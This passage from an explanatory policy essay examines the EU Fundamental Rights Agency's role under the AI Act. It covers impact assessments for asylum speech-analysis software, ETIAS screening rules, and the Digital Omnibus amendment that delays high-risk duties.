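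Now suppose that interviews and documents alone would expose 70 of the 100 false claims, and that adding the software raises this to 80. The authority then exposes ten more false claims but also makes 30 uncorrected errors against people telling the truth. If linguists could achieve about the same without the software, it would fail the necessity test. Even if they could not, its use would be hard to justify as proportionate, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution.

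A real authority would struggle to obtain these numbers. It often never learns an applicant's true origin, so it cannot use its own files to count the software's mistakes. It would have to rely on tests with speakers of known origin, who may sound different from a frightened applicant. If the supplier reported only the average accuracy, the authority could complete its assessment without noticing the problem for minority speakers.

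The authority might also never have to make an assessment. Article 6(3) contains a filter, which exempts some systems in high-risk areas if they pose no significant risk of harm, and a provider could use it by claiming that the software performs only a preparatory task. FRA illustrates this danger with speech analysis, where an uncorrected error can affect the asylum decision even if the task is preparatory.

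Article 27 has no equivalent of FRA's fourth step. The Charter still requires necessity and proportionality, but a deployer could address every item in the article without discussing either. The last item covers measures to take once risks materialise, when an applicant may already have been refused asylum. Because the system is used in asylum, the authority does not have to enter even a summary of its assessment in the EU's database.

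### FRA's advisory roles

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, has since drafted a questionnaire for these assessments with input from FRA, though the AI Office decides the final text. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced the draft on 16 November 2026. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office invited deployers to test the questionnaire on their own systems. Deployers will have to use it once it is final. The draft follows the structure of Article 27, so FRA's input does not by itself make necessity and proportionality a separate step.

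FRA has a permanent seat on the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board of member state representatives. The other permanent members are the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standardisation bodies. According to FRA (2026), another 174 members from civil society, universities and industry serve two-year terms. The Forum first met on 19 June 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it adopted rules of procedure at its second meeting, on 16 November, and elected two co-chairs, one from the campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from the Portuguese company Starkdata.

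FRA's seat on the Forum is secure, but it is one of 179, and the Forum's advice is not binding. The Forum also started late. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, points out in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that choosing the members took nine months, so the Forum had no part in important work on guidelines in early 2026.

FRA has a more specific task in ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visa-free visitors. The system's screening rules compare details such as an applicant's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation with indicators of security, migration or epidemic risk. If the details match the indicators, an official examines the application. Details such as nationality and place of residence could together act as proxies for ethnic origin.

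FRA is one of five members of the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board. The others are two data protection bodies and two representatives from the rights structures of Frontex, the EU border agency. The board regularly appraises the screening rules and sends recommendations to a separate Screening Board. But the Screening Board is also advisory, and a unit at Frontex sets the risk indicators. The AI Act will be of little help for some time, since AI components of ETIAS and similar databases that enter service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply.

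FRA also works with the Council of Europe, whose Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. The EU signed it that month. Article 16 of the convention covers assessing and mitigating risks, and in November 2024 the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a non-binding method for doing this, called HUDERIA. FRA contributed expertise to the committee's work, but governments and the Commission, which negotiated for the EU, decided the convention's content.

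### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most duties for high-risk systems had begun to apply, the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act. The proposal led to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a fair point about the FRIA, since the duty to conduct one was due to start on 2 August 2026, more than three months before the AI Office published even a draft of the questionnaire.

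FRA did not oppose every delay, but it said that simplification must rest on evidence and must not lower existing protection. It also urged governments and companies to prepare for the high-risk duties whatever happened to the timetable. The EU's data protection bodies took a similar view. They supported the aim of reducing administrative burdens, but not at the expense of fundamental rights, according to Pingen (2026) in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint statement with EDRi and other groups, went further, calling on lawmakers to reject the whole amendment.

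Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment in summer 2026. Duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, asylum and policing, will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment sets fixed dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

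According to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation*, providers that use the filter must still register their systems, as the data protection bodies had wanted. But they no longer have to include a summary of their reasons or a list of the countries where the system is available. They must keep a full assessment, which national authorities can request. Outsiders will generally be able to see which exemption a provider claims but not why it thinks the exemption applies. FRA had recommended monitoring the filter, and this makes the database less useful for that purpose.

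National rights bodies, such as equality bodies, keep their access to documents under Article 77, but they must now ask the market surveillance authority instead of asking providers and deployers directly. The authority has to obtain the documents if necessary and respond without undue delay. An equality body investigating the speech software would in many cases have to go through the national data protection authority, which may supervise AI in asylum. The new rule covers information as well as documents, requires the authorities to cooperate, and does not affect any right to ask companies directly under other laws. Whether access improves will depend largely on how quickly the authorities respond, and FRA had already found some data protection authorities short of resources.

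The amendment also changed Article 27. Under the original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the FRIA had to complement any data protection impact assessment. Deployers may now refer to relevant parts of that assessment or copy them into the FRIA. This avoids duplicate work, but it could reinforce the tendency FRA found in its interviews to treat privacy as the main right at stake. For example, an asylum authority could copy several pages on the security of its voice recordings without usefully addressing wrongful refusals.

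One change follows FRA's advice more closely. In 2022 the agency asked for a clear legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias. The original Act gave that basis only to providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to deployers of those systems and to other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary and other data would not work. Whoever uses the sensitive data must keep them secure and delete them after correcting the bias. The extension allows bias testing but does not require it.

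ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) concluded that lawmakers had rejected some of the most dangerous proposals but still weakened protection. That seems right for the high-risk rules, even though lawmakers also widened the permission to test for bias. The delay alone leaves people without the new safeguards for longer, and the delay is longest for some systems already in use. If the asylum authority's software is in service before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply.
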